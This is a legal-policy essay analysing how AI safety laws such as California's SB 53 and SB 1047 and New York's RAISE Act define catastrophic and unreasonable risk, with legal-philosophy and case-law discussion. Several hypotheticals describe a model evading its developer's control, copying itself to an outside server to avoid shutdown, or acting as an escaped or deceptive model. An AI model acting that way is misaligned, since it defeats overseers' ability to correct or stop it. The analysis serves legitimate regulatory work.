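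A list of events also settles what counts as a catastrophic risk, but it misses whatever the drafters did not think of or chose to omit. Connecticut's list omits loss of control, so if a model escaped its developer's control and caused a disaster there, the risk would count as catastrophic only if the events fitted another item. A legislature can add a phrase such as "or similar events" to cover the omissions, but then somebody has to decide which events are similar.

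The last option is for the drafter to name who decides, for example by making a risk material if an agency or an auditor judges it so. The standard may then mean only whatever that person thinks. In *Liversidge v Anderson*, a British case from the Second World War, a regulation let a minister detain people if he had "reasonable cause to believe" that they had hostile origins or associations. The judges held that it was enough for him to believe honestly that he had reasonable cause, so the word "reasonable" gave no protection against a sincere but careless minister. According to *Reasonableness and Objectivity* (MacCormick, 1999), lawyers have since disapproved of the decision so widely that it has almost no weight as a precedent. A drafter who names a decision-maker should therefore also provide for someone to check the decision.

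Sometimes a statute can stop defining its terms because people already agree in practice on what they mean. *Toward a Jurisprudence of Social Values* (Greenstein, 2015) points out that a typical speed-limit sign does not indicate whether the figure is a maximum or a minimum. Drivers and police all read it as a maximum, because the signs would be useless otherwise. SB 53 is still new, so companies and regulators have had little time to reach a similar agreement on what counts as a "material" risk from AI.

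### Whether legal usage makes words less evaluative

If lawyers applied "reasonable" often enough, it might become something like a technical term, and its evaluative meaning might fade even without a definition. *Examining Evaluativity in Legal Discourse*, by Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues, a group of philosophers at the University of Zurich, looks for signs of this by comparing opinions from the US Courts of Appeals with comments on Reddit. It does not simply count evaluative words, because a judge has to mention unfair or unlawful acts whatever tone she takes.

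The researchers studied pairs of adjectives joined with "and". Adjectives paired this way usually have similar connotations, so people write "dishonest and unfair" but rarely "dishonest and fair". Someone who writes "unfair and rude" is probably using "unfair" to condemn, while "unfair and ambiguous" sounds more like a description. The researchers chose 24 adjectives, 18 of them evaluative, including "reasonable", "improper" and "unlawful". They collected 49,199 pairs from the opinions and 69,211 from Reddit, then looked up the adjective paired with each chosen one in a dictionary that scores words from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive).

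Ignoring plus and minus signs, the partner words had an estimated average strength of 0.236 in the opinions and 0.362 on Reddit. The gap held separately for words of praise and of blame, and for moral, legal and epistemic words (those about evidence and reasoning). Willemsen and colleagues conclude that legal professionals use these adjectives less evaluatively than lay people do. They checked whether judges just have a more learned vocabulary, and found that only 10 to 28 percent of the partner words, depending on the group of adjectives, were unique to the opinions. They also admit that a word can be stronger in one setting than in another, as "good" is when it comes from a piano teacher who never praises anyone, and they have not yet corrected for this.

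The study measures tone, and judges may condemn something just as strongly in less emotional words. Willemsen and colleagues also treated "reasonable" as a word about reasoning, grouping it with "logical" and "consistent", whereas a law on AI releases would apply it to conduct. They studied court opinions, not statutes. The result fits the idea that legal training makes people write less emotionally, but it gives drafters no reason to expect that a court could apply "unreasonable" to a model without weighing its dangers against its benefits.

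### Whether a judge makes law or finds it

Suppose New York had kept its first text, the company had released its model, and a court had then found the risk unreasonable and penalized the company. The company would want to know whether its release broke the law as it stood at the time, or whether the court filled in the law afterwards and applied it retroactively. Philosophers disagree about this because they disagree about what a legislature does when it enacts an open-ended word like "unreasonable."

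Hart thought that in doubtful cases the judge really chooses, and that a decision later courts follow works very much like an agency regulation. On this view, the court in New York would have made a small piece of law. The legal philosopher Roger Shiner argues that Hart's language of judicial rule-making left him open to the criticism that Ronald Dworkin made famous.

Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, distinguished two kinds of discretion. A sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced men on patrol has to use judgement but can choose the wrong men, whereas no choice is wrong if he is told to take any five. Dworkin accused Hart of giving judges the second kind, which he called strong discretion, when they have only the first.

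He also distinguished a concept from the various conceptions of it. A father who tells his children to treat others fairly wants them to do what is actually fair, even if it differs from the examples he had in mind, and he may later admit that something he used to do was unfair. Similarly, a legislature that bans unreasonable risk lays down a concept, and judges must look for the conception that best fits and justifies the rest of the law. A judge who does this applies existing law, so the company would already have been in breach on the day of the release.

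This view makes sense of how people argue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin thought Hart was wrong to suppose that lawyers all follow shared linguistic criteria. If they did, two lawyers who agreed on every fact but disagreed about "unreasonable" would seem to be confused about English, when in fact they disagree about which risks people should run. It is harder to believe that there is always a best conception precise enough to decide whether a risk of one in 100,000 is too much. The rest of the law accepts some deadly risks from cars and medicines and rejects others, and it may fit several answers equally well.

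The legal philosopher Joseph Raz defended a stricter version of Hart's position. He held that the law contains only what people can identify from sources such as statutes and judgments, without moral argument. On his view, an evaluative word in a statute directs officials to reasons outside the law. He compared this to a court applying foreign law. An English judge who decides a contract dispute under French law does not make French law part of English law. A judge who rules that a risk is unreasonable therefore makes new law, although she has a legal duty to make it for good reasons and may do it badly. So on the day of the company's release, there may have been a right moral answer but no legal one.

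John Gardner reached a similar position by studying the word "reasonable". *The Mysterious Case of the Reasonable Person* (Gardner 2001) recalls his having understood it in law to mean "justified", no more and no less. *The many faces of the reasonable person* (2015) describes the reasonable person test as a source of standards from outside the law, from which courts have to construct legal ones. By writing "reasonable", lawmakers leave the question to whoever decides the case. Gardner gives an English example from 1957, when Parliament changed the defence of provocation in murder trials so that the jury would determine whether the provocation was enough to make a reasonable man do as the defendant did. This in effect told judges to stop setting that standard themselves.

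If the statute leaves the question to others, the result depends heavily on who decides it. In four experiments by Jaeger (2021), lay people's judgements of what was reasonable depended on how others behaved and never on whether a precaution was worth its cost. An agency's economists, by contrast, would probably start with the cost.

The Scottish legal philosopher Neil MacCormick took a position between Hart's and Dworkin's. He agreed with Dworkin that a court applying "reasonable" is not a junior legislature, but did not accept the rest of Dworkin's theory. He argued against Hart that people and businesses guide themselves by "reasonable care" every day without waiting for an official to specify it. They could not do that with a statute whose regulations had not yet been written. This is a good argument about driving, but it is weaker for frontier AI, where developers have few settled practices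 to follow.

MacCormick considered reasonableness partly objective, in two respects. Everyone has to meet the same standard, so a clumsy driver cannot excuse himself by saying he did his best. Some ways of weighing factors are also wrong, because they leave out something relevant, count something irrelevant or grossly distort a factor's importance. Within those limits, though, careful and impartial people can weigh the same factors differently, and several answers may be reasonable.

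Two of his cases show this weighing. When a passenger fell out of the open door of a moving bus, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, did not blame the company for running buses without a closed door or a central pole to hold. Such buses had run for years without an accident of this kind, and either change would have been expensive and inconvenient. But courts found employers at fault for letting window cleaners balance on ledges without any protection. Some safety systems were impracticable or too costly in certain buildings, but the danger of falling was obvious and the employers could have taken some precaution.

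He also divided the decision into two parts. Which factors count is a question of law, and a court's answer binds later courts, while whether somebody behaved reasonably in the circumstances is a question of fact, and the answer binds only the parties. In a New York case from 1969, a lease allowed a tenant to sublet with the landlord's consent, which the landlord could not withhold unreasonably. The landlord, Yeshiva University's development foundation, refused to accept Planned Parenthood as a subtenant because the group, which promoted contraception, was controversial. The judge ruled as a matter of law that the landlord could consider only factors that would matter to any landlord, such as the subtenant's finances and the legality of its business.

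On MacCormick's account, the judge's choice of factors settles the law for everyone, while the final weighing decides one case, and a company that knows the factors can prepare for it. If a court held that the benefits of vaccine research count when it judges an AI release, other companies could rely on that ruling. They would learn much less from a ruling that held only that one company's release was unreasonable.

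A legislature can name the relevant factors in the statute, and MacCormick gives two British examples. The Occupiers' Liability Act 1957 requires people who control premises to take reasonable care of visitors and to be prepared for children to be less careful than adults. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 directs courts to consider, among other things, each side's bargaining strength and whether the customer knew about the term. Neither list is complete or fixes how much each factor weighs, but both leave people with less to guess.

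### Whether vague terms are unavoidable or useful

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron calls a word contestable, and not merely vague, when people propose rival standards for it and each claims that theirs expresses the word's real point. For example, some people would call an AI release unreasonable if its expected harm exceeds its expected benefit, while others would do so if it exposes strangers to a deadly risk without their consent, however large the benefit.

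Waldron thinks that such a word can still guide conduct, because it makes people think for themselves. The company's managers can ask whether their reasons would satisfy the people at risk, even if they can't predict the verdict. On this view, a judge takes part in an argument that the legislature deliberately left unfinished, and she chooses between the rival standards for the time being. She makes law to that extent, though she presents her choice as the best reading of a shared word.

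Timothy Endicott, another legal philosopher, argues that for some conduct lawmakers have no precise alternative. Asgeirsson (2012), in *Vagueness, legal content, and legal interpretation*, sets out his argument and criticises part of it. Endicott calls words like "reasonable" extravagantly vague. They combine several dimensions with no common unit, so in many pairs of cases neither is clearly more reasonable than the other.

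Suppose that one model slightly raises the chance of an epidemic and speeds up vaccine research, while another makes a billion-dollar cyberattack more likely and saves small firms a lot of money. If nobody can rank the two, nobody can draw an exact line between reasonable and unreasonable releases. A regulator could draw a line by using money as the common unit, since governments already put a price on reducing the risk of death. But she would have to decide what to pay for a life, and people who think that consent matters more than price would not accept that the line marks what is reasonable.

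If Endicott is right, the word does not settle borderline cases, so a judge has to develop the law to decide them. Endicott sees this as an advantage where courts are competent to do it, and he thinks uncertainty about liability can also encourage people to avoid creating risks. The philosopher Roy Sorensen denies that vagueness has value either as a way of delegating power or as an incentive.

Asgeirsson defends limited delegation against Sorensen but thinks that people overestimate the value of vagueness. Endicott argued that vagueness is valuable because it is a necessary means to a legislature's goals. Asgeirsson replies that it is only a side effect. Someone who drives to work has a reason to value the car but not the exhaust fumes, even if the car cannot run without producing them. Similarly, a legislature has a reason to value a word that covers all the considerations that matter,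 but not the vagueness that comes with it. That seems right, so a drafter should reduce the vagueness whenever she can do so without dropping a relevant consideration. She also has to keep it within the constitutional limit on vague laws.

Asgeirsson also doubts that courts have special expertise in the purposes of negligence law or contract law. He would often have courts settle borderline cases by the purposes that legislators stated during the legislative process, when they had reason to be sincere. A drafter can help by stating in the text the restriction's purpose and whether the legislature meant to protect people from every avoidable danger or only from dangers that outweigh the benefits.

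### A test for drafters

These arguments suggest four questions to ask about each evaluative word in a draft.

1. Does one easily identified feature nearly always outweigh everything else? If so, write a rule about that feature.
2. If not, does anyone know enough to set a figure that will still make sense when the legislature next revises the statute? If nobody does, leave the figure out for now.
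3. How many decisions a year will turn on the word, including companies' private decisions? If there will be many, have an agency publish detailed rules before any penalty applies.
4. If the word stays open, which considerations count, and which do not? Put them in the text, together with the purpose.

The size of the harm in New York's first text passes the first question, and the legislature was right to use numbers for it. The word "unreasonable" fails that question because the benefits of a release sometimes matter as much as its dangers. It probably fails the second too, as long as nobody can estimate the dangers with any confidence. Since every release by a large developer would have depended on that word, the answers to the last two questions support using agency rules and a list of factors. The company could have learned from these whether its vaccine research would count in its favour.

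## Defining catastrophic risk by numbers, listed events and qualifiers

California's lawmakers used numbers for the size of a catastrophe and adjectives for its likelihood, and they put both into one long sentence. In the text that AGORA reproduces, a risk is a "catastrophic risk" only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The risk is "foreseeable and material".
2. The danger is that a frontier developer, by building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model, will "materially contribute" to a harm.
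3. The harm is large enough, meaning that more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or that property damage and losses exceed $1 billion.
4. The harm arises from a single incident.
5. In that incident the model does one of three things. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it commits a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

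The definition then excludes risks from information that the public can already find elsewhere in a similar form, from lawful federal government activity, and from harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

The meaning of conditions 3 and 4 is largely settled, since a lawyer can usually apply them by counting. Condition 5 has a fixed list of events, but some of the words in that list are open to interpretation. Conditions 1 and 2 are almost entirely open to interpretation.

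### How the wording changed during 2025

SB 53 began as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. When the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed it in April 2025, the bill used the term "critical risk". The definition changed a good deal before the governor signed the bill in September.

| Element | March 27 version | July 8 version | Enacted version |
|---|---|---|---|
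| Link to the harm | Will "result in" it | Will "materially contribute to" it | Will "materially contribute to" it |
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Financial harm above $1 billion | Damage to rights in money or property | Damage to rights in money or property | Damage to or loss of property, ignoring lost equity value |
| What can be added together | No rule | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
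| Cyberattacks | Any | Any that the model conducts or assists | Those the model conducts with no meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes by the model | Any needing intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Extortion, theft, serious or violent felonies | Murder, assault, extortion, theft |

Amendments prepared for a July 16 hearing lowered the casualty figure from 100 to 50, so that the definition would cover, for example, an attack that would kill 70 people. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained the other main amendments, including a revenue threshold and outside audits, but gave no reason for this one. The change appears only in the marked-up bill at the end of the committee's analysis, and the summary at the front still refers to more than 100 deaths.

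Most later changes narrowed the bill. According to the committee's September analysis, they were made "to address opposition concerns". They included the exclusions, the rule about equity and the merger of a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that of catastrophic risk. According to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, lawmakers replaced dozens of lines between September 2 and September 5 with language that restricted who could claim whistleblower protection.

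The adjectives "foreseeable" and "material" were in the text from March and never changed. The July and September analyses repeat them without explanation, so a court would find very little there about what the legislature meant.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, called the definition "vague and overreaching", according to an Assembly floor analysis. Part of its complaint concerned models "materially likely" to cause harm, a phrase that appears in neither the July version nor the enacted one. But it was right that the definition lacks an objective threshold for likelihood. Three other trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected similarly to the whistleblower rules, under which an employee must believe that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger". They called these terms inherently subjective and asked for a bright line.

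### Counting people, property and incidents

The natural reading of "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" counts the dead and the seriously injured together, so an attack that killed 30 people and seriously injured 25 would meet the threshold.

SB 53 does not define "serious injury", and other California statutes define similar phrases differently. For battery, the Penal Code treats a concussion or a broken bone as a serious bodily injury. For workplace accidents, the Labor Code generally requires a hospital stay for treatment, an amputation or serious permanent disfigurement. Suppose a chemical release kills 20 people and damages the lungs of 40 others, of whom 25 need treatment in hospital. Counting all 40 injuries as serious brings the total to 60, which is enough to meet SB 53's threshold, but counting only the hospital patients brings it to 45, which is too few.

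The $1 billion property figure is firmer. Property includes intangible property, so stolen trade secrets and destroyed software count, but a fall in a company's share price does not. It is less clear whether lost income counts. If a cyberattack stops a factory from shipping goods for a week, the lost sales may not be "property", especially since the drafters removed an earlier reference to "rights in money". If courts exclude lost sales, a cyberattack would need to do much more damage to pass $1 billion.

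People can disagree about where a "single incident" ends. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers fought over whether the two planes were one "occurrence" or two, because the answer determined whether some insurers owed their limit once or twice. The courts found one occurrence for insurers bound by a policy form that defined the word, while a jury found two under policies that left it undefined. SB 53 does not define "incident", so the same argument could arise over a computer worm that spreads through ten companies in a week.

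### The listed events

The governor's working group had advised policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what people already accept from older technologies such as search engines. The committee's staff justified listing particular events partly on this basis, arguing that each listed capability would have required expert knowledge before frontier models existed. This is a good reason for including biological weapons, but a poor one for including theft and assault, which people commit without any expertise. The staff also argued that a model might commit those crimes with little or no human prompting, which is a better reason for including them.

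The list has gaps that the July version did not have. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to write malicious software, chooses the targets itself and causes $2 billion in damage to hospitals. The July version would have counted this because the model assisted a cyberattack. The enacted text counts a cyberattack only if it had no meaningful human oversight, and the gang directed this one. The findings at the start of SB 53 list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among lawmakers' concerns, but the definition covers only part of it. The definition also does not cover a model that explains to a saboteur how to flood a town by opening a dam, since a dam is not one of the listed weapons.

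The word "meaningful" is also hard to apply. A gang member might approve each of the model's actions without reading it, or check on the model once a day. If meaningful oversight requires some understanding of what the model is doing, that gang's attack is on the list, but an equally damaging attack by a gang that supervised the model closely is not.

Conduct counts as a listed crime when it would have been one "if the conduct had been committed by a human". Murder and theft depend on a person's state of mind, and SB 53 does not specify what state of mind a court should imagine the human having. Suppose a model running a water plant without supervision adds too much of a chemical and poisons 60 people. A human who did this by mistake would not be a murderer. The March version would have covered grossly negligent killings, but the enacted list does not.

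"Expert-level assistance" could mean advice as good as a specialist's, or help that lets a novice do what otherwise only a specialist could. The two readings give different results when a professional virologist asks the questions, because she may receive excellent advice that she did not need. "Materially contribute" would probably exclude that case anyway, since the model would have made little difference to the outcome.

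"Evading control" clearly covers a model that copies itself to an outside server to avoid a shutdown, but it is less clear whether it covers a model that ignores one instruction to stop and obeys the next. The model only has to evade its developer or its user, not both, so evading a user could still count as a listed event even if the developer can switch the model off.

The exclusion for public information requires judgement as well. Suppose the steps for making a pathogen are scattered across forty scientific papers and a model assembles them into clear instructions. Each fact is public, but the instructions may not be publicly accessible in a "substantially similar form". The committee's staff contrasted a search engine, which might point to information about deadly pathogens, with a frontier model that can synthesize the information and guide a user through manufacture. That contrast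 supports keeping assembled instructions within the definition. A developer also can't claim the exclusion by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer, because the public source must be something other than a foundation model.

The exclusion for other software has almost no effect, because it removes harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and condition 2 already excludes that harm.

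### Differences in Illinois, Connecticut and New York

The engrossed bill of the Illinois General Assembly has the same figures, the same three events and the same three exclusions as California's act. Three smaller differences in its definitions could matter:

- **Equity.** California excludes lost equity value. The Illinois definition of property does not. Unless another clause of the signed act does so, a collapse in share prices after an AI-driven cyberattack might count towards the $1 billion.
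- **Who is a frontier developer.** California covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, while Illinois covers a person who "trains" one. A company that trained a frontier model in 2025 and now only sells access to it is plainly covered in California. In Illinois it could argue that it no longer qualifies, and that its model therefore cannot pose a "catastrophic risk" there, because the risk has to come from a frontier developer's activities.
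- **Research access.** Illinois does not treat sharing a model mainly for research as deployment, while California's exception mentions only development and evaluation. This changes little for the definition of catastrophic risk, which also covers development, storage and use.

Connecticut's list leaves out loss of control, but the omission matters only when an escaped model causes a disaster without doing anything that is on the list. If the model at the water plant had evaded its operators before it poisoned 60 people by mistake, the event would be on California's list but not on Connecticut's.

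New York's first text used the term "critical harm" and did not require the harm to come from a single incident. The amended text is modelled on California's definition and lowers the casualty figure from at least 100 to more than 50, so an attack expected to kill 70 people would meet the new threshold but not the old one. A developer that operates in all four states could reasonably use California's list for its risk assessments and check the Illinois treatment of equity separately, rather than keep four definitions.

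### What "foreseeable" excludes

Under California negligence law, an event can be foreseeable without being more likely than not. It is enough that a reasonably thoughtful person would take account of it when deciding what to do. The California Supreme Court explained this standard in *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), where a drunk driver's car struck a man who said he could not get out of a telephone booth in time because the door jammed. The court held that a jury could find the accident foreseeable, since the booth stood close to a busy road and cars do run off roads.

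A court might borrow this meaning for SB 53, though nothing in the Act requires it. "Foreseeable" would then exclude very little. The company that put the yearly chance of an epidemic at one in 100,000 has taken account of the possibility. Even a company that ran no tests would have trouble calling a biological attack unforeseeable, because lawmakers named biological attacks, hacking and loss of control in the Act's findings. The word might still exclude a harm caused in a way nobody had imagined when the company released the model, but only until researchers published a demonstration of it.

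### Three readings of "material"

Most of the work therefore falls on "material", which has at least three plausible meanings.

On the simplest reading, a risk is material if its probability is above some minimum. This fits the common use of "material risk" to mean one that isn't remote, and it would give companies a clear test if anybody set the minimum, but nobody has. The minimum would need a time period, because a chance of 1 in 10,000 each year becomes about 1 in 1,000 over ten years. It would also need to specify whether it applies to each model or to all of a company's models together. The definition refers to the risk from "a frontier model", so a company with 20 models, each with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of causing a disaster, could find every one of them below a cutoff of 1 in 1,000, even though their combined yearly chance would be about 1 in 500.

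Safeguards raise a similar problem. A model might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe if released without filters and a 1 in 100,000 chance with them. The definition concerns what the developer's actual use or deployment will contribute to, which suggests that the estimate should account for the filters. But the developer's framework has to identify capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk" before it describes how the developer reduces the danger, and at that stage it makes more sense to leave the filters out. A company that estimates only the risk with filters could miss why it needs them.

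The second reading weighs probability against magnitude, as American securities law does. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the company Basic had publicly denied being in merger talks while it was negotiating a merger. Shareholders who sold after the denials sued, and the question was whether the talks had been material. The US Supreme Court held that the materiality of an event that may or may not happen depends on balancing how probable it is against how large it would be for the company. The Court rejected a proposed rule that talks become material only when the parties agree on price and structure. It accepted that this rule would be easier to follow, but thought it would leave out information that investors cared about.

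On this reading, an unlikely risk can be material if the harm would be enormous. Multiplying probability by harm is a crude way to balance them, but it shows the effect. If an epidemic has a one in 100,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 1,000 people, the average is 0.01 deaths a year. If it would kill a million people, the average is 10 deaths a year. The probability is the same in both cases, so a minimum-probability test would treat them alike.

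Under the third reading, the test is whether a reasonable reader would consider the risk important. The Supreme Court used this test for shareholders in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), and in *Basic* it treated weighing probability and magnitude as a way to apply the test. SB 53 has no shareholders, so a court would have to choose someone else as the reasonable reader, perhaps a California resident or an emergency planner. The choice matters because residents may care about more than expected deaths. They might consider a small risk important because nobody asked for their consent, while a planner with a fixed budget might rank the same risk below earthquakes.

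The rest of the Act gives some evidence for choosing between these readings. It also prohibits "materially false" statements and requires companies to publish "material" modifications to their frameworks. In those phrases "material" means important, and reading it as a minimum probability would make no sense. Courts often presume that a word has one meaning throughout a statute, though the presumption is weak for a word this common.

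The whistleblower rules suggest that the bar for a catastrophic risk is fairly low. The July version of the bill would have let an employee report that her company's activities "pose a catastrophic risk". The enacted version requires a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk, and those words would add little if every catastrophic risk were already a substantial danger. The Act also directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, which include informing the public about serious dangers.

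Weighing probability against magnitude seems the best reading of "material", with the reasonable reader as a check. Condition 3 already requires more than 50 casualties, so "material" could reasonably be read as concerning only probability. But that figure is a minimum, and harms above it range from 51 deaths to millions. A test that ignored that range would treat a 1-in-10,000 chance of 60 deaths the same as a 1-in-10,000 chance of a pandemic. Weighing probability against magnitude still doesn't produce a number. The judges in *Basic* could infer how likely the merger was from board resolutions, instructions to bankers and talks between the companies, but a court would have no comparable record for an AI-assisted epidemic that has never happened.

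### Three numerical cases

Three hypothetical cases show how the settled and open parts of the definition work together. In each, the event is on the list and the model materially contributes to it.

| Case | More than 50 people or $1 billion in one incident? | Minimum probability | Weighing | Reasonable reader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of 10,000 deaths | Yes | Fails at a cutoff of 1 in 1,000, passes at 1 in 100,000 | Average of 1 death a year | Probably important | Open |
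| 1-in-10 yearly chance of 40 deaths | No | Passes any likely cutoff | Average of 4 deaths a year | Important | Not catastrophic |
| Ten separate incidents of $300 million each | No | Passes if they are likely | $3 billion in total | Important | Not catastrophic |

Whether the 1-in-10,000 chance of 10,000 deaths counts as a catastrophic risk depends entirely on what "material" means. Two careful lawyers could agree about every figure and give opposite advice, because one uses a cutoff of 1 in 1,000 and the other thinks thousands of deaths are important even when they are very unlikely. If "material" requires weighing probability together with severity, the company should treat the risk as material or be ready to explain why an average of one death a year is too little. No court or agency is known to have decided how much risk is enough to be material.

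In the second case the average is four times as high, but the size requirement excludes it. Most people would worry more about a 1-in-10 chance of 40 deaths than the statute's term implies. The case might still meet the requirement, because an attack that kills 40 people usually injures others, and 11 serious injuries would bring the total to 51. Estimates of death tolls are also uncertain. If there is a one-in-five chance that the attack would kill more than 50 people instead of about 40, the yearly chance of a large enough harm is 1 in 50, which may well be material.

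Together, the ten incidents cause three times the damage the threshold requires, and they might be almost certain to happen, yet none of them alone passes $1 billion. The July version would have let the attorney general add them together if they formed one scheme, such as a series of thefts by the same escaped model. Under the enacted text, she would have to argue that the ten thefts were one incident, which is plausible if the model exploited the same flaw ten times over a weekend but much less plausible if the thefts were spread over a year. The size and single-incident rules make both the second and third cases quick to decide, but they exclude harms that are larger on average than some they include.

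### Remote scenarios and the fear of neglect

A lawyer advising a developer can read "foreseeable and material" as permission to set aside remote scenarios. There is a practical case for this reading, because almost any capable model could contribute to 51 deaths through some imaginable chain of events. A company that had to treat every such chain as a catastrophic risk would fill its reports with speculation and might bury the serious dangers. In July the committee's staff described the definition as a high threshold that would capture "only the most dire situations", which supports the lawyer's reading, though the comment was about the size of the harm.

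The opposing worry is that the company makes the estimate. If its staff test a danger lightly and put the chance at 1 in 10 million, they can call the risk immaterial and ignore it. A rival that tests thoroughly and finds a chance of 1 in 5,000 will have more to disclose. The objective meaning of "foreseeable" helps, because a company cannot make a danger unforeseeable by refusing to look for it. "Material" has no equally simple answer, since a low estimate may be correct, an honest mistake or a convenient guess.

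The July version of the bill required each developer to explain how, if at all, it excluded models from its safety protocol because they did "not pose material catastrophic risks". The committee's amendments narrowed the exclusion to models "incapable of" posing such risks. The enacted text drops the provision and requires the framework to apply to the developer's frontier models generally. A developer therefore cannot leave a whole model out of its framework, but it no longer has to list what it has set aside.

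The qualifiers could also weaken incident reporting. One kind of reportable incident is harm resulting from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". Suppose a terrorist uses a model's advice to release a pathogen that kills 60 people, and the company had honestly rated the chance of such an attack at one in ten million. On a literal reading, the risk was never material, so no catastrophic risk has materialized, and the company might argue that it need not report the deaths. The other kinds of reportable incident involve stolen model weights, loss of control or a deceptive model, so they would not cover this attack.

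A court would probably reject the argument, because the Act's purpose is to alert officials to such events and the deaths are strong evidence that the estimate was wrong. Legislators could remove the doubt by amending the definition of an incident to cover harm of the listed size and kind, whatever anyone had estimated beforehand. The adjectives would then apply only to harms that have not yet happened, whose likelihood somebody has to judge.

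## Making "unreasonable risk" the test of a developer's duty

SB 53 does not forbid a company to release a dangerous model. Legislators have twice tried to forbid the release of any model that poses an unreasonable risk. California's SB 1047 contained such a ban when Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's RAISE Act included one when it became law in December 2025, but the ban was removed three months later. No court is known to have applied either text, so what the test would have required has to be inferred from the bills' wording and from negligence law, where judges have used the phrase "unreasonable risk" for generations.

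### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

As it stood in June 2024, SB 1047 would have required a developer to write a safety protocol before training a model with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million worth of computing (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). The protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Auditors use the same phrase to mean that they are highly confident, though not certain, that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement.

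In August the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, changed the phrase to "reasonable care" throughout. Calvin explained the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. He wrote that developers cannot foresee every harm because models can behave in unexpected ways. Reasonable care is also the most common standard in tort law, the law under which injured people sue for compensation.

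The change would have mattered to a careful company whose tests were inconclusive. Suppose the company with the vaccine model had run every test that experts recommended and still could not tell whether the model would help someone culture a pathogen. It would have taken the reasonable care that the August wording required, at least in its testing, but it would have needed better tests to give the reasonable assurance of safety that the June wording required.

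The amendment did not change a separate provision. The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that both chambers passed barred a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. This ban does not mention care, so on a literal reading a developer could test thoroughly, sensibly conclude that a release was safe, and still break the law because the risk was in fact unreasonable.

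A court would probably have judged the risk by what the company knew or should have known at the time, as courts do in negligence cases. That would have made the ban similar to the duty of care, but not identical. The ban would still have kept a model off the market if the risk remained unreasonable after the company had taken every available precaution.

### Critical harm and the factors for judging care

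SB 1047 covered four kinds of critical harm:

1. Mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model conducted them or gave precise instructions for them.
3. Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, if a human who did the same would have committed a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence.
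4. Other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The drafters gave a figure for damage but none for "mass casualties", so a court would have had to decide whether an attack that killed 30 people qualified. The fourth item would have covered a saboteur who used a model's advice to flood a town, which SB 53's closed list does not cover, but someone would have had to judge which harms were comparable to those listed.

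Harm from information that "an ordinary person" could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. Calvin explained that a model that assembled obscure virology papers into a usable plan for a weapon would still be covered, because an ordinary person could not do that. SB 53's wording leaves it open to argument whether such a model would be covered.

The bill did not define "unreasonable". Its supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* described unreasonable risk as an extremely common legal standard, meaning a risk "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable". That definition relies on the word "reasonable", which then needs a definition of its own.

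The bill was more specific about care. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. These factors were "relevant but not conclusive".

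A company could have learned from these factors which records to keep. But they cover only its procedures and omit how likely and how bad the harm was, what a further precaution would have cost, and whether the model did any good. The list is also tied to "reasonable care", so a court might not have applied it to the ban on release. The company could not have learned from the text whether its vaccine research counted in its favour.

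Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have asked a court to stop a release before anyone was hurt, but the bill allowed penalties only for a violation that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million, the same as the fixed maximums in New York's first text. For a $1 billion model, SB 1047's limits would have been ten times higher.

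### The arguments and the veto

The committee's staff called the ban "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect, because it would prevent a release only in extreme cases. Supporters added that developers already owed reasonable care under tort law, and that the bill made this duty clearer. If so, the bill was new mainly in letting the state act before a disaster, without waiting for victims to sue.

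The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) objected to an early draft, arguing that liability should rest with the user who meant to do harm, because a developer cannot foresee or block every use of its model. Under negligence law, however, a person who carelessly makes a foreseeable crime possible can be liable for its results, as a landlord can be if he ignores a broken lock in a building with frequent burglaries. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of nuclear operators, who stay liable for harm caused by third parties if they failed to take adequate security measures. The Chamber's argument is stronger for openly released models, because a company can no longer fix or switch off a model once it has published the weights.

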